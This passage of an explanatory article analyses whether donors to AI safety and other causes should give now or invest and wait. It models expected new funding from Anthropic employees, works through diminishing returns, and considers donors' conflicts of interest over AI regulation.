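A donor who invests $1 at 7 percent a year has $1.14 after two years. If the field's funding has tripled by then, and the good done grows with the logarithm of funding, an additional dollar will do a third as much good as it does now. Her $1.14 will then do as much good as 38 cents would today.

She can't be sure that funding will triple. If p is the chance that it triples, and it otherwise stays the same, the expected value of the saved dollar is:

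1.145 × (1 − p + p ÷ 3)

The donor should give now if she thinks the chance that funding triples is above about 19 percent, because a saved dollar would then be expected to do less good than a dollar given today. If returns instead grow with the square root of funding, a dollar saved until after a tripling does as much good as 66 cents given today, and the threshold rises to about 30 percent.

A donor might also find better projects in 2028. The next table shows what the saved dollar buys if the number of projects at every level of quality stays the same or doubles.

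| Field's funding after two years | Same number of good projects | Twice as many good projects |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | $2.29 | $4.58 |
| Unchanged | $1.14 | $2.29 |
| Twice as much | $0.57 | $1.14 |
| Three times as much | $0.38 | $0.76 |
| Ten times as much | $0.11 | $0.23 |

If funding triples, the number of good projects would have to grow 2.6-fold for waiting to do as well as giving now. A donor who can't tell today which of several groups is any good would also lose nothing by waiting if two years of results let her pick one that does 2.6 times as much good as her current choice. If both changes happened, it would be enough for the number of good projects to grow by about 62 percent and for her choice to do about 62 percent more good, which isn't far-fetched in so young a field.

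Coefficient Giving's plan makes waiting look somewhat better, for two reasons. If it succeeds in creating more organisations that can use money well, a dollar in 2028 will do more good than the simple example suggests. Its yearly commitments to AI safety have also nearly tripled since 2025, so some of the expected fall in returns has already happened, before the Anthropic money arrives.

The strongest argument for saving is that the new money might never come. A crash in AI shares would also hurt many existing donors, who have wealth in AI too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that funding triples, a 30 percent chance that it stays the same and a 20 percent chance that it halves. A saved dollar is worth 99 cents on average, almost the same as a dollar given now, even though tripling is much more likely than the 19 percent threshold. After a crash, good groups would be laying people off,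 and a donor with cash could keep some of them running for little money. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX's collapse left the Long-Term Future Fund with less money and more applicants.

This works only if the donor keeps her savings in something that doesn't lose value when AI companies do. If her investments lose half their value in the crash, the average drops to 73 cents.

The example also leaves out the risk that saved money will be spent too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, and how it goes depends largely on what people did beforehand, money saved until afterwards may be useless. Even if the field's funding doesn't grow at all, a 13 percent chance of this is enough to cancel the investment return. For a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years, this risk may be a better reason to give now than anything Anthropic's employees do.

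A donor who wants the benefit of giving early, while large funders are short of staff, has to find a group that can spend the money soon. Some gifts do more good if the new money arrives. Suppose a donor pays $1 million for a service that advises new donors, and its advice makes $40 million of their gifts do a quarter more good. The service then does as much good as another $10 million of gifts would, but it does almost none if the new money never arrives.

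### New money for other causes

Anthropic's employees can choose their own charities, and other charities besides AI safety groups are preparing for the money. GiveDirectly has found investors for a supply chain that would get cheap mobile phones to many more of the people it sends cash to. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new fortunes are a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, it said it expected much more funding for the kind of work GiveWell supports.

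The same amount of new money would lower the value of further donations more in small causes than in large ones. If returns are logarithmic and no new projects appear, an extra $1 billion a year would lower the value of the next dollar in AI safety by 35 percent. In global health, which receives about $300 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' count, the drop would be only 0.3 percent, though it would be larger for GiveWell's programmes, which are a small part of that total. In work against factory farming, which received under $100 million a year by an older 80,000 Hours count, the drop would be about 90 percent.

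If the new donors care about farm animals even a little, a donor to that cause has more reason to hurry than a donor to AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. But he isn't relying on it, because groups linked to effective altruism learned from the FTX collapse not to depend on one funder. As with AI safety, the percentages are too high if animal groups can start many new projects.

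### Will AI money favour some kinds of safety work?

Some critics of the AI industry fear that the new donors will fund research into making advanced AI safe and neglect campaigns to slow or stop its development. This could happen even if the donors are honest, because people who thought it was reckless to build such systems mostly didn't take jobs at Anthropic. Its employees are therefore likely to believe that careful companies can make advanced AI safe. If they become the field's largest donors, a young researcher who wants to work on a pause may find it much easier to get paid for testing models.

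The donors' wealth also gives them a reason to dislike strict AI rules, even if they intend to give it all away. Suppose a law slowed AI development and cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent. At the offer price, the sums promised to charity would fall by about $25 billion, 13 times what donors expect to give to AI safety this year. A generous donor could sincerely conclude that the law would do more harm than good.

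She would probably be wrong if the law made people even slightly safer. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans, by the earlier estimate. Even if each charitable dollar does ten times as much good as an ordinary dollar, the law would only have to lower the risk by about 0.7 basis points to make up for the lost donations. But nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision would depend heavily on the donor's own guess about the law, and it is easy to guess too low when a higher guess would mean giving up money.

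Slowing AI development may not hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose about 16 percent on 30 November, while investors were discussing an essay in which Dario Amodei said the company would delay training its next leading model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic-Aktie* attributes the rise to a general recovery in AI shares, so the delay may have had little effect. A long, government-imposed halt across the industry would be a much harder test of whether slowing down hurts the share price.

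Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action don't show that its money would support rules the company opposes. The founders will decide what to do with the largest of the promised sums, and they also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a trust chooses most of the board, and its members are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

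Coefficient Giving has tried to keep some distance from Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their own Anthropic shares into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. When Smith told Berger that some people see his organisation as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely wasn't, and that it didn't have the same personal stakes as the rival companies' leaders. This answers the charge of personal greed, but Smith also reports that Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving and that it is likely to be one of the main channels for their money. An organisation in that position might hesitate to fund a campaign against Anthropic.

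The new donors could also make the field more varied. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the listed donations for 2026. More than 2,000 Anthropic employees deciding separately would almost certainly back some projects it has rejected. But they share an employer and often a view of AI, so they may still leave the same gaps.

If the new money favors some kinds of AI safety work over others, the case for giving now is much stronger for the kinds it favors. Suppose it triples funding for technical research and none of it reaches groups that campaign for a pause. A dollar saved for two years and then given to research would do as much good as 38 cents given today, while a dollar saved for the campaigns would do as much as $1.14 given today. A donor who wants to support both should fund the research first, unless the campaigns could affect an upcoming vote in the legislature.
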